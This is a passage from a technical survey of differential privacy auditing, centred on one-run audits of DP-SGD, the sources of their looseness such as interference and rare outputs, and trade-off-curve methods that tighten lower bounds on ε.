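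Their hardness proof encodes a logic problem in randomised response. The program picks a random setting of some of a formula's variables, publishes it, and reports its secret bit with a possible flip. The probability of a flip is half the share of settings of the remaining variables that make the formula false. A flip probability of at least 1/4 gives ln 3-DP, so the program is ln 3-DP if and only if, for every setting it could publish, at most half the settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. Deciding this is complete for coNP^#P, a class that contains NP and the rest of the polynomial hierarchy. No efficient method can approximate ε or δ either, unless P = NP. The problem remains decidable for programs that have loops but work on finite data. Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih (2023) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* that it is then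 complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

More recently, *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (Shi and Ma, 2025) separates the two mistakes an auditor can make, which are accusing a program that satisfies the privacy guarantee and accepting one that violates it. The auditor draws n outputs from the program on each of two fixed neighbouring datasets. Shi and Ma construct a test that wrongly accuses a program with at most a chosen probability, whatever the program's output distributions. But they also prove that any auditor that rarely makes this mistake will accept some violating program almost as often as it accepts programs that satisfy the guarantee. This holds for every n, even if the auditor only has to catch gross violations.

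The impossibility no longer holds under the monotone likelihood ratio assumption, meaning that a larger output is stronger evidence for one of the two datasets. Laplace noise of fixed scale and Gaussian noise of fixed variance both satisfy it. Shi and Ma show that, under this assumption, their test's chance of missing a clear violation shrinks towards zero as n grows, except for violations that appear only at false-positive rates close to one. A single step of DP-SGD also satisfies the assumption. Let x be the noisy sum along the canary's gradient, in units of the clipping norm and with the other gradients subtracted. If the canary joins the batch with probability q, the likelihood ratio is 1 − q + q · exp((2x − 1)/(2σ²)), which increases with x.

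*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proves another impossibility result, for auditors who cannot choose what goes into the training data and can only compare known members with known non-members. If the two groups do not overlap, so that each example could have come from only one of them, a valid audit cannot confidently reject any value of ε, even for an algorithm with no privacy at all. This is because the difference between the groups could explain any difference in their scores. A one-run audit avoids this problem by flipping a fair coin to decide whether each audited example is included in training.

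### Why a known algorithm is different

These lower bounds rely on programs that leak only through outputs that almost never occur. An auditor who knows that a mechanism adds Gaussian noise can rule such programs out. Gilbert and McMillan note that if the algorithm is known and trusted, a feasible number of outputs may be enough, for instance to estimate the mean of its noise distribution.

The complexity results do not rule out easy cases. Gaboardi and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Murtagh and Vadhan, who showed that computing the best total guarantee for a chain of private components exactly is as hard as counting the solutions to a logic formula. Approximating that guarantee to any desired accuracy, however, takes only polynomial time. Engineers can compute a proven ε for DP-SGD because it is a chain of noisy steps whose form is known in advance.

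Auditing also requires less than verification. To establish a lower bound on ε, an audit only has to limit how often it wrongly reports a privacy violation, and the one-run theorem provides that limit for every program, known or unknown.

The worst-case results still apply when an audit is meant to certify unfamiliar code. If the code could contain any fault, the auditor cannot assume that its noise is Gaussian. No practical number of clean audits can rule out a leak that occurs once in a billion runs.

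### Three ways to miss a leak in one run

Keinan and colleagues studied an auditor that knows the algorithm completely, chooses the best possible canaries and makes the best possible guesses, but can run it only once. They use the variant with pairs of examples and assume δ = 0.

Efficacy, the measure of an auditor's success, is the expected share of correct guesses among those the auditor makes. For an ε-DP algorithm, efficacy is at most p(ε) = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the accuracy of randomised response. As the number of guesses grows without limit, the one-run bound approaches the true ε if and only if efficacy approaches p(ε).

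Three simple algorithms illustrate how the auditor can fail. All three have infinite ε, meaning they provide no privacy, so a tight audit would have to be right almost every time. But even the best auditor does little better than chance on each of them.

The Name-and-Shame algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns that record's coin flip with certainty and nothing about the others. If the auditor makes k guesses, the expected share of correct guesses is 1/2 + 1/(2k), or 50.5% for 100 guesses. Guessing only about the published record doesn't help, because one correct guess is weak evidence when someone with no information would be right half the time. DP's guarantee covers even the most exposed record, but an auditor who needs many guesses must also guess about records that the output hardly exposes.

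All-or-Nothing publishes the entire dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. Its efficacy is 1/2 + p/2, which is again 50.5% when p = 1%. At that value of p, the full dataset would appear about ten times in a classic audit with 1,000 runs, but no audit limited to one run can rely on a rare event occurring. An auditor who looks at only one run will also usually miss a bug that exposes the training data in 1% of runs.

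XOR takes one bit per record and publishes whether the number of ones is odd or even. An attacker who knows all the bits but one can work out the last, and differential privacy is supposed to protect against this attacker. The one-run auditor, however, sets every bit by a coin flip and guesses without having seen any of the results. Given the output, each bit is still equally likely to be zero or one, so the efficacy is exactly 1/2 no matter how the auditor guesses. This is a pure case of what *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) calls interference. The paper treats an audit as communication over a noisy channel, where the auditor's coin flips are the message and the algorithm is the channel.

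### How often the best guesser is right

Keinan and colleagues prove that these three gaps account for the whole difference between one-run efficacy and the ceiling p(ε). Their main tool is a version of the privacy loss that allows for the auditor's ignorance of the other coins. For canary i and output o, let

ℓᵢ(o) = ln( Pr[o | coin i shows heads] / Pr[o | coin i shows tails] ),

where both probabilities average over all possible results of the other coins. Since heads and tails were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the best guess about coin i a probability p(|ℓᵢ(o)|) of being right. An auditor who must make k guesses should therefore choose the k canaries with the largest |ℓᵢ(o)|. This leads to a chain of one equality and three inequalities:

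Best efficacy with k guesses

= the average, over outputs o, of the mean of p(|ℓᵢ(o)|) over the k most exposed canaries

≤ the average, over outputs o, of p(|ℓᵢ(o)|) for the single most exposed canary

≤ the largest value of p(|ℓᵢ(o)|) for any canary and any output

≤ p(ε).

Each inequality replaces an average with a maximum, and in the last one the average is over the other coins. The table gives the value of each line for the three examples, where p is the probability that All-or-Nothing publishes the data.

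| Algorithm | Mean over k guesses | Most exposed canary, average output | Most exposed canary, worst output | All other coins known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-and-Shame | 1/2 + 1/(2k) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All-or-Nothing | 1/2 + p/2 | 1/2 + p/2 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each algorithm loses everything at a different step. Real algorithms can lose something at all three.

If the auditor must guess about every canary, the efficacy equals 1/2 plus half the total variation distance between the output's distributions under heads and under tails, averaged over all the canaries. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, whereas ε depends on the largest ratio. An output that has probability 0.001 under heads and zero under tails has an infinite ratio but adds only 0.001 to the distance. This is why an auditor who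 cannot abstain does poorly on algorithms that only occasionally reveal a record.

### When a single run is enough

The equality at the top of the chain also implies that the one-run bound is tight, meaning that it approaches the true ε as the auditor adds canaries, if and only if the number of canaries with |ℓᵢ| ≥ ε′ grows without limit for every ε′ below ε. These canaries can be a small and shrinking share of the total, because the auditor can abstain on the rest. Without abstention, the condition is much stricter, because it must be possible to process the output further into something close to randomised response for nearly every canary.

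Local algorithms, which handle each record separately, always meet the condition that allows abstention. The other coins do not affect the part of the output that concerns canary i, so averaging over them changes nothing, and ℓᵢ is the full privacy loss of the procedure applied to that record. If this procedure produces its worst output once in 1,000 runs, then 100,000 canaries will yield about 100 fully exposed ones. In effect, one run on m canaries is a classic audit with m runs of the per-record procedure.

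The three examples fail to meet the same condition. Name-and-Shame exposes only one canary, no matter how many the auditor adds. XOR exposes none, and All-or-Nothing exposes none in most runs.

These limits concern information, so an audit cannot exceed them by using a faster computer. The ideal guesser knows ℓᵢ(o) for every canary, but with m canaries, computing each value may require a sum over 2^(m−1) possible results of the other coins. Keinan and colleagues assume the guesser can do this and acknowledge that the computation might create an additional gap. A practical audit may therefore fall short of the limits.

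### Adding gradients

DP-SGD is not local because it adds the gradients in a batch together. A count, the simplest sum, shows how badly addition can interfere with a one-run audit. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether each of 10,000 identical canaries is included, and the algorithm publishes exactly how many were. Anyone who knows 9,999 of the flips can deduce the last one, so ε is infinite. The auditor knows none of the flips and sees only a count close to 5,000. If the count is o and there are n canaries, the best guess about any one of them is right with probability 1/2 + |o − n/2|/n. On average this is at most 1/2 + 1/(2√n), which is 50.5% for 10,000 canaries. Abstaining on some canaries doesn't help, because the count reveals equally little about each one.

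An auditor who inserts gradients directly can avoid the problem by using Dirac canaries, the single-coordinate gradients that Nasr and colleagues introduced. If each canary has its own coordinate, the canaries' effects never mix. An auditor who sees each intermediate model and knows the learning rate can recover the noisy gradient sum at every step and read each canary's coordinate from it.

Even random canary gradients work well in a large network. With a million parameters, two random gradients have a cosine of about 0.001. If 1,000 such canaries are each included with probability 1/2, and the auditor subtracts their average contribution, the other canaries change the measurement of any one canary by only about 1.6% of its size.

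Even without interference, the one-run audit is not tight. A single full-batch step with the noise set for ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is μ-GDP with μ of about 0.5. For |ℓᵢ| to reach 2, a canary's reading must land about 3.75 standard deviations from its own mean in the direction that favours the correct guess, or even further in the opposite direction. Only about one canary in 10,000 does so, and an auditor with 1,000 canaries will probably see none. Getting 100 such canaries takes about a million in total, but then 2mδ equals 20 and the penalty for δ in the one-run theorem largely cancels the gain. The outputs that determine ε are too rare, which is a milder form of the gap in All-or-Nothing.

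### More canaries than coordinates

With one Dirac canary per coordinate, the number of canaries cannot exceed the number of parameters. Keinan and colleagues asked whether an auditor might do better by placing several canaries in the same coordinate, even though they would interfere with each other somewhat. To study this, they removed the noise and random batches from DP-SGD. The resulting algorithm, Count-In-Sets, divides n canaries into sets of size s and publishes the number included from each set.

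When the set size s is 1, the algorithm publishes every coin and the audit is trivially tight. When s = n, it publishes a single count and the audit fails. The audit is also tight for any fixed s, because the algorithm is then local, with each set acting as one record. Keinan and colleagues prove that the audit remains tight even if s grows with n, as long as it grows more slowly than log n.

A count of zero or s determines every coin in the set, because all the coins must then agree. This happens with probability 2^(1−s) for each set, so the expected number of fully exposed canaries is n · 2^(1−s). With a million canaries, that is about 1,950 in sets of 10 and about two in sets of 20. The theorem also states the converse, that the audit is tight only if s grows more slowly than log n, but this condition seems slightly too strict. If s is half of log₂ n, the expected number of exposed canaries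 is 2√n, which grows without limit. The true threshold is therefore a constant multiple of log n.

The model isolates interference, but its ε is infinite because it has no noise. Tightness for Count-In-Sets therefore does not imply tightness for DP-SGD. To study the trade-off with noise, Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters, 100 steps and a sampling rate of 1/10, setting the noise for ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. All the gradients were Dirac canaries. The auditor saw every step and made 100 guesses, guessing "in" for the 50 canaries with the highest readings and "out" for the 50 with the lowest.

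The mean lower bound over 200 simulations rose from 0.49 with one canary per coordinate to 0.62 with eight. Canaries in the same coordinate share a reading, so 100 guesses about 8,000 canaries cover only the 12 or 13 most extreme coordinates instead of the 100 most extreme. More extreme readings are more informative, and up to a point this outweighs the uncertainty about which of the eight canaries were included. With still more canaries per coordinate, interference between them outweighs the benefit and the bound falls.

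Even the better figure is less than a third of the ε that the noise was set for. With one canary per coordinate there is no interference, so interference cannot explain the low bound in that case. The auditor had only 1,000 canaries and made only 100 guesses. With so few, the statistical correction is large and the most revealing readings are mostly absent. Keinan and colleagues meant the simulation to illustrate their theory, and its network is tiny, with 1,000 parameters. The simulation is good evidence that one canary per coordinate is not always the best choice, but it is a poor guide to what a one-run audit can achieve on a large model.

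### Revealing the answers along the way

Interference arises because the auditor doesn't know the other coins. Showing the guesser every coin except the one being guessed would address this and match the attacker in the definition of DP exactly, but it would make the audit invalid.

Keinan and colleagues show this with an ε-DP algorithm that computes the XOR of all the bits and publishes it through randomised response. A guesser who knows all the other bits can deduce the remaining one from the published value, and will be right if that value is correct. Because every guess depends on the same published value, the guesser gets all n bits right with probability p(ε) and all of them wrong otherwise. At ε = 1 there is a 73% chance of a perfect score, and with enough canaries a perfect score would appear to certify an arbitrarily large ε.

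Adaptive one-run auditing avoids this by revealing only the earlier answers. The guesser goes through the canaries in any order, guesses or abstains on each, and then learns that canary's true coin before moving to the next. The audit still needs only one training run, because the auditor reveals the coins after training. It also remains valid, because the proof by Steinke and colleagues already allows for a guesser who knows the earlier coins. Keinan and colleagues needed only a small change to let the guesser choose the order.

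Adaptive guessing can raise an auditor's accuracy from chance to 100%. If an algorithm groups the bits into pairs and publishes the XOR of each pair, an ordinary one-run auditor is right half the time. An adaptive auditor abstains on the first bit of each pair, learns its true value and uses the XOR to deduce the second bit, so all its guesses are correct.

Adaptivity also helps with counts. Suppose a guesser guesses only when certain. In a set of 10 canaries, an ordinary guesser can act only if all 10 coins agree, which happens about once in 500 sets, so it averages 0.02 guesses per set. (Keinan and colleagues give 0.002, which is the probability that the coins agree, but the guesser can then guess all 10.) An adaptive guesser subtracts each revealed coin from the count and can guess with certainty once the remaining coins must all be the same. It averages about two guesses per set, whether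 the set contains 10 canaries or 1,000.

Keinan and colleagues also compared the two methods on one full-batch step of DP-SGD, again with 1,000 parameters and ε = 2. The ordinary auditor's bound began to fall with more than five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive auditor's bound continued to rise. The paper leaves sampled batches and multiple steps to future work. An attack on a real network would be harder, because the guesser would have to work out how each revealed coin changes the evidence about the rest. With a count, the guesser can simply subtract the revealed coins, but the effects of ordinary training examples on a network are not simply additive.

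### Do the limits bind DP-SGD?

Keinan and colleagues write that all three gaps have versions in DP-SGD and that interference in particular, which they call the key barrier to one-run auditing in their abstract, "still looms large". Annamalai and colleagues cite the same work but conclude that the challenges it describes "do not particularly limit DP-SGD", so an audit that is both efficient and tight could be possible. Earlier in their survey, however, they take the loose results of one-run audits as a sign that there may be fundamental obstacles.

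The theorems' conclusions depend on the threat model, and they are most favourable to an auditor who inserts gradients and sees every step. Suppose there are m canaries, each with its own coordinate, and no other training data. Poisson sampling decides independently whether each canary joins a batch, and each coordinate receives its own noise, so the training run splits into m separate copies of a mechanism with a single canary. The full run is then a local algorithm, and it provides the same evidence as m runs of a classic audit. The one-canary mechanism is also the worst case in the standard privacy proof for DP-SGD, so the auditor isn't testing an unusually easy target.

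In this setting, interference depends on how the auditor designs the canaries, and the conclusion of Annamalai and colleagues is right. Ordinary training data would bring back some interference, because the auditor doesn't know which examples were in each batch. But a gradient of length C spread over a million coordinates adds little to any one of them.

The remaining gap is due to rare outputs, and much of it comes from how the one-run theorem converts guesses into ε. The theorem must hold for every algorithm, so it cannot rely on the readings being independent and Gaussian. An auditor who assumes a particular trade-off curve can use that information. The limits that Keinan and colleagues prove apply to audits that count correct guesses and compare the count with randomised response, so they do not rule out a tight bound from the same training run under stronger assumptions.

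Not all of Keinan and colleagues' results apply directly to DP-SGD. The formula for efficacy does, since it follows from Bayes' rule and holds for any algorithm. The comparison with p(ε) and the condition for tightness require δ = 0, which DP-SGD's Gaussian noise rules out. Keinan and colleagues expect the same gaps to appear when δ is small, because an algorithm with a very small δ almost always behaves like one with δ = 0 and a similar ε. This is plausible for the gaps, which only make audits looser, but the positive result for local algorithms still does not prove that one run can recover the ε of DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵.

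Interference is a greater concern when the auditor can insert only training examples. The network then determines the gradients, and thousands of examples are not guaranteed to have gradients in separate directions. If many share a direction, the update along it resembles a count of a large set, and the one-run audit fails in that case. Pillutla and colleagues saw a related effect in their experiments with several runs, where adding canaries eventually lowered the bound. These are reasons to expect interference, but Keinan and colleagues do not calculate ℓᵢ for a real network, so their theory cannot predict how much of ε such an audit would miss.

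Efficacy can be no higher when the auditor sees only the final model, because discarding the intermediate models cannot add information about the coins. If the result is then weak, the theorems cannot be used to determine whether the cause is interference, information lost during training or a smaller actual leak.

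## Tests on simple noise mechanisms

When an audit of a neural network returns a low bound, the cause may be the attack, the statistics or a proven ε that is too high. Simple noise mechanisms remove most of this uncertainty because the true ε follows from a formula, the best guess is easy to work out and the canaries do not interfere with each other. In the tests below, the auditor flips a coin for each canary, the mechanism adds separate noise to each result, and the auditor guesses the coins from the noisy values. If the bound is still below the true ε, the cause is how the audit converts guesses into ε.

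### Gaussian noise with μ = 1

Suppose a mechanism encodes each coin flip as 0 for tails or 1 for heads and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1. This mechanism is 1-GDP, and its true ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 4.38. The privacy loss at a noisy value x is x − 1/2, so the best rule is to guess heads whenever x is above 1/2. This rule is right with probability Φ(1/2), or 69%. The binomial theorem of Steinke and colleagues converts every accuracy to ε as if randomised response had produced it, which here gives ln(0.69/0.31), or only about 0.81.

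The auditor could abstain from guessing unless an output is more informative, but such outputs are very rare. For the privacy loss to reach 4.38 in either direction, x must be above 4.88 or below −3.88. The more likely of the two, given the coin, requires noise of 3.88 standard deviations and has a probability of 5.2 × 10⁻⁵. The other adds about 1% to that. Only about one canary in 19,000 therefore gives such an output. With 100,000 canaries, the auditor would get about five, and guessing all five correctly would certify an ε of just 0.2. Ten million canaries would give more than 500 such outputs, but 2mδ would then be 200, and the theorem's penalty for δ would prevent the auditor from ruling out even ε = 0.

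Steinke and colleagues worked through this case with 100,000 canaries (they used coins of ±1 and noise with variance 4, which also gives μ = 1). The best lower bound on ε was 2.675, obtained by guessing about 1,510 canaries, of which 1,439 guesses were correct. That accuracy of 95.3% corresponds to a point estimate of 3.0, so most of the shortfall from the true ε arises before any allowance for chance or δ. Those allowances together lower the bound by another 0.3. The Gaussian mechanism satisfies ε = 2.675 only at a δ of about 0.0039, 393 times the δ used in the audit.

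The trade-off curve gives a very different answer from the same guesses. With the threshold at the midpoint, both error rates equal Φ(−μ/2), and therefore

μ = 2 · Φ⁻¹(accuracy).

An accuracy of 69% gives μ = 1, the true value. Sampling error lowers the estimate only slightly. If 6,915 of 10,000 guesses are correct, the 95% lower limit on the accuracy is 68.4%, so μ is at least 0.96 and ε at least 4.2. The binomial theorem gives a lower bound on ε of only 0.77. The auditor doesn't need to observe any outputs with a privacy loss of 4.38, because the Gaussian shape determines how often they occur.

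This calculation treats the 10,000 guesses as independent, which is correct here because every coin has its own noise. Guesses from one training run may be dependent, and the three methods that use a trade-off curve in a one-run audit differ mainly in how they handle this.

### Reconstruction games

*Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) treats the audit as a game in which the auditor tries to reconstruct the coins. The auditor hypothesises that the mechanism is f-DP for a particular curve f, and rejects this if too many guesses are correct. The analysis finds the largest plausible number of correct guesses by comparing each score with the score one lower.

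Suppose the auditor makes r guesses about m canaries, and let p_w be the probability that exactly w of them are correct. Pick a canary at random and consider the outputs for which the auditor guesses it correctly and gets at least v guesses right in total. Now change that canary's coin and keep everything else the same. For the same outputs, the auditor is now wrong about this canary and has at least v − 1 correct guesses in total. Under f-DP, a set of outputs that has probability x with one value of the coin has probability at most 1 − f(x) with the other. Averaging over all canaries and coins gives

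Σ_{w ≥ v} (w/m) · p_w ≤ 1 − f( Σ_{w ≥ v} ((r − w + 1)/m) · p_{w−1} ).

The left side of the inequality depends on the probability of a score of at least v, and the right side on the probability of a score of at least v − 1. If a score of at least v has a 5% chance, the inequality may therefore require a score of v − 1 to have some minimum probability. Repeating the step gives minimum probabilities for v − 2, v − 3, and so on. If these minimums add up to more than one, no f-DP mechanism can produce a score of at least v with a 5% chance, so an auditor who observes v can reject f at 95% confidence.

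The argument changes one coin at a time and does not require the guesses to be independent, so it must also hold for mechanisms that leak in some runs and not in others. For example, a mechanism could publish nothing in 95% of runs and, in the other 5%, apply randomised response with 69% accuracy to every coin. In those 5% of runs, an auditor would guess as many coins correctly as with the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, yet the mechanism satisfies μ-GDP with μ = 0.34. An auditor who guesses every coin, counts the correct guesses and wants 95% confidence for every mechanism therefore cannot reject values of μ above 0.34. This limit corresponds to an ε of 1.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and adding canaries does not raise it.

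Abstention also helps here. If the auditor guesses only on the most informative 1.5% of canaries, as in the example from Steinke and colleagues, the inequality allows a bound of about 3.3 with enough canaries to eliminate sampling error. This is better than 2.675 but well below 4.38. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the best results reported for Mahloujifar and colleagues' procedure with the true ε of Gaussian noise and found a gap in every setting, although Mahloujifar and colleagues describe the procedure as tight.

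### Bits through a noisy channel

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* treats the mechanism as a noisy channel in which differential privacy limits how much information about each coin flip can reach the guess.

Let α be the probability that tails arrives as heads, and β the probability that heads arrives as tails. With the other coins fixed, f-DP requires β ≥ f(α), and this remains true after averaging over the other coins because f is convex. The mutual information between coin and guess is 1 bit if the guess is always right and 0 if it is unrelated to the coin. For a fair coin it equals

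I = h((1 − α + β)/2) − (h(α) + h(β))/2,

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of a coin with bias x. Setting β = f(α) and taking the largest value over all α gives a ceiling u_f for any guess.

A guess with error rate e carries at least 1 − h(e) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. The error rate therefore cannot fall below e_f, where 1 − h(e_f) equals the ceiling u_f. For Gaussian noise with μ = 1, the ceiling is 0.11 bits and the lowest possible error rate is 31%, which agrees with the direct calculation.

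If the guesses are independent, the number of errors among n of them tends to be at least as large as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e_f. The auditor computes an upper confidence limit for the error rate, finds the curve in the chosen family with that value of e_f, and converts the curve into ε. The paper gives two ways to compute the limit, a simpler one from Hoeffding's inequality and one from the binomial distribution. For 10,000 guesses and an observed error rate of 31%, the Hoeffding limit is 1.2 percentage points above the observed rate and the binomial limit is 0.8 points above it.

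The auditor cannot abstain from guessing with this method. If the auditor ranks the canaries and keeps only the guesses with the highest scores, whether one guess is kept depends on all the other scores, so the kept guesses are no longer independent.

The information argument also shows what interference costs. For canary i,

1 − h(e_i) ≤ I(coin i; guess i) ≤ I(coin i; guess i | all other coins) ≤ u_f.

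The two middle terms are equal only if the guess about canary i doesn't depend on the other coins. With interference, therefore, even the best possible attack has an error rate above e_f. The second problem is variance, because guesses that share the same noise tend to be right or wrong together, so their average gains less precision as n grows than an average of independent guesses would.

The paper derives two conditions for a successful one-run audit. With n canaries, the mechanism must have at least n independent sources of noise, and n must be large enough for the average error rate to be stable. A noisy sum meets the first condition if each canary has its own coordinate. With far more canaries than coordinates, the auditor can gain more evidence only by running the mechanism again.

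These conditions are good guidance for an auditor who guesses every coin, but the paper goes further and calls avoiding interference "an unquestioned design principle". In the simulation by Keinan and colleagues, however, eight canaries per coordinate gave a higher bound than one. Their auditor abstained on most canaries, a case the noisy-channel analysis does not cover.

### Ranking the scores

Xiang and colleagues restore abstention by calculating how accurate the highest-ranked guesses should be. They first replace the mechanism with a simpler one that has the same trade-off curve. For any trade-off curve f, let P be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Q have density −f′(1 − x) there, with any remaining probability at 1. The trade-off curve between P and Q is exactly f. For an f-DP mechanism and one canary, some randomised processing turns a draw from P or Q into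 the mechanism's output for the corresponding value of the canary's coin. The output therefore reveals no more about the coin than the draw does.

Their main theorem extends this from one canary to n. Under an assumption discussed below, an auditor of any f-DP mechanism is no more likely to make u or fewer errors than an auditor who has n independent draws, one per coin, from P or Q. The second case is much easier to analyse:

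1. Each draw has a privacy loss ℓ, and the auditor uses |ℓ| as the score. The best guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|ℓ|).
2. The auditor keeps the r guesses with the highest scores. Let W be the rank of the highest discarded score, expressed as a fraction: W = 0.98 means that 98% of all possible scores are lower. W follows a Beta(n − r, r + 1) distribution.
3. Once W is fixed, the r scores above it behave like new independent draws from the part of the distribution above W. Each of these guesses is wrong with the same probability, γ̄(W), which is the average error rate in that part.
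4. The number of errors is therefore binomial with r trials and error probability γ̄(W). Averaging over W gives the probability of u or fewer errors.

If this probability is 5% or less, the auditor rejects f. For a family such as the Gaussian curves, the lower bound is the largest μ that the auditor can reject. Steps 2 and 3 use order statistics, the statistics of ranked samples, which give the method its name.

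The binomial theorem uses the number of canaries only in its allowance for δ. Apart from that allowance, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 give the same result whether the auditor chose the 1,510 from 100,000 canaries or had only 1,510. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single guess chosen as the best of 10¹⁰⁰. That guess should almost always be right, even for a fairly private mechanism, so its success is weak evidence of a leak.

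In the Gaussian example, the method closes most of the gap between the lower bound on ε and the true value. With μ = 1, the 1,510 most informative canaries out of 100,000 should produce about 72 errors, and the example has 71. The 95% lower bound on μ is 0.94, which corresponds to an ε of 4.1 instead of 2.675. Guessing all 100,000 coins, with 69% correct, raises the bound on ε slightly, to about 4.3. The binomial theorem gives 0.80 for the same guesses.

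The auditor therefore no longer needs to abstain when the curve is correct and every guess carries some information. Xiang and colleagues tested this on a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.8 and 100,000 canaries. Their bound rose steadily with the number of guesses, whereas the binomial theorem's bound rose and then fell. They warn that an auditor of a real system should still leave out near-random guesses.

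### What the independence argument requires

The theorem about n canaries doesn't hold for every f-DP mechanism. Xiang and colleagues assume that the auditor's chance of being wrong about any one canary is at least the lowest error rate that f allows, however the other guesses turned out. Independent guesses and some dependent ones meet this condition.

Xiang and colleagues show that their assumption fails for All-or-Nothing with a publication probability of δ. If the auditor learns that many other guesses were correct, the coins are almost certainly public, so the next guess will be correct too. A perfect score has a probability of at least δ, far more than independent draws would allow. They consider such mechanisms contrived and state that their experiments satisfy the assumption because no canary exposes another.

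The assumption also matters for less extreme mechanisms. Suppose the mechanism that sometimes applies randomised response does so in 10% of runs instead of 5%. It satisfies μ-GDP with μ = 0.39, but an audit of a run that applies randomised response would report a value close to 1. One audit in ten would then be badly wrong, although the stated confidence allows only one in twenty. The reconstruction-game inequality avoids this error but gives weaker bounds on Gaussian noise.

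The proof also has a gap when the auditor abstains. It replaces the guesses one at a time with guesses based on independent draws, while keeping the selected canaries fixed, and relies on the claim that no replacement makes errors more likely. But the auditor selected those canaries for their high original scores, and the new draws have not been selected this way. In the Gaussian example, replacing the selected guesses raises their error rate from 5% to 31%. The proof therefore covers dependent guesses only if the auditor guesses every coin.

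None of this affects the tests on simple mechanisms. The noise is separate for each coin, so the guesses are already independent, no replacement is necessary, and the calculation with ranked scores is exact.

### Results on four mechanisms

The table compares the binomial theorem with methods that use the mechanism's own trade-off curve. Xiang and colleagues report both bounds for the subsampled Gaussian mechanism, and Steinke and colleagues report the binomial bounds for randomised response and Gaussian noise. The other figures are calculated from the formulas, assuming the auditor's accuracy equals its expected value.

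| Mechanism | δ | Canaries | True ε | Binomial theorem | Mechanism's own curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 0 | 10,000 | 4 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Laplace noise | 0 | 10,000 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Gaussian noise, μ = 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.68 | 4.1 |
| Subsampled Gaussian, q = 0.9 | 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 1.88 | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| Subsampled Gaussian, q = 0.9 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000,000 | 1.88 | 0.52 | 1.83 |
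| Subsampled Gaussian, q = 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Subsampled Gaussian, q = 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

For randomised response with δ = 0, the binomial theorem already uses the correct curve, so changing the curve would not improve the bound. For Laplace noise, the binomial theorem needs abstention and the Laplace curve does not, but both give nearly the same bound.

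The differences are larger when δ is positive. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* tested a version of randomised response that also reveals each coin completely with probability 10⁻⁵. The binomial theorem came close to the true ε when it was 0.25 or 1 but left a clear gap when it was 4. The noisy-channel method closed the gap at all three values and needed about a tenth as many canaries. The reduction was similar for Laplace noise, where both methods were eventually tight.

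Xiang and colleagues also used a much larger δ of 0.01 with ε = 3.2. With more than 100 canaries, the binomial theorem gave no useful bound, while their own bound stayed close to the true value. Another test used 100 guesses about a mechanism with a claimed ε of 1 and the same δ, for which about 27 errors would be normal. With only 10 errors, their method rejected the claim and the binomial theorem did not. At δ = 0.1, the binomial theorem could not reject the claim even with no errors. Values of δ this large are unusual in practice, but the binomial theorem has the same problem when δ is small and there are many canaries.

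On Gaussian noise, Xiang and colleagues found that their bound approached the true ε as the number of canaries grew, even though they guessed only a fifth of the coins. When the guesses were independent, their bound was almost as good as the one from the noisy-channel method, which used all the coins.

The subsampled result is the closest of these to DP-SGD, but it comes from a simulated mechanism with no network or ordinary training data. Xiang and colleagues start with a list of coin flips, keep each one with probability q, set the rest to zero and add Gaussian noise once. This resembles a single DP-SGD step in which every canary has its own coordinate and the auditor sees the noisy sum. Real training repeats the sampling thousands of times, and the auditor has to combine the evidence about each canary from all the steps.

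Sampling makes the audit harder because most coins never reach the output. The true values in the table correspond to a μ of about 0.4 before sampling. At q = 0.1, an auditor who guessed every coin would be right only 50.8% of the time, and would typically need about 11,000 guesses to show with 95% confidence that there was any leak. This is why, even with a million canaries, the bound at q = 0.1 reaches only about 80% of the true ε, compared with 97% at q = 0.9. DP-SGD often uses q near 0.01, where a single step reveals even less.

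### If the real curve has another shape

The trade-off curve methods test whether the mechanism is at least as private as a given curve. To report an ε, the auditor must also assume that the mechanism's real curve belongs to the same family.

The same guessing accuracy can correspond to very different values of ε, depending on the noise mechanism. When the auditor can guess 69% of the coins correctly, randomised response has an ε of 0.81 and Laplace noise has an ε of 0.97, both with δ = 0, while Gaussian noise has an ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor who mistook randomised response for Gaussian noise would therefore report more than five times the true ε, and using more canaries would increase the auditor's confidence in that estimate without correcting it.

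The test itself would still be correct, but the auditor would introduce an error when converting μ into ε. Randomised response with 69% accuracy violates μ-GDP for every μ below 1, because at a false-positive rate of 31% its false-negative rate is lower than those curves allow. However, a mechanism can violate a Gaussian curve at moderate error rates and still satisfy the (ε, δ) guarantee that the curve implies, since at δ = 10⁻⁵ that guarantee mostly concerns very rare outputs.

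An auditor who only wants to check a claim can avoid this conversion. If engineers claim that their code adds Gaussian noise with μ = 1, the auditor can test that curve directly, and a rejection contradicts the claim whatever the code's real curve is. The conditions on dependence still apply. If the mechanism samples its data, the auditor tests the exact subsampled curve instead.

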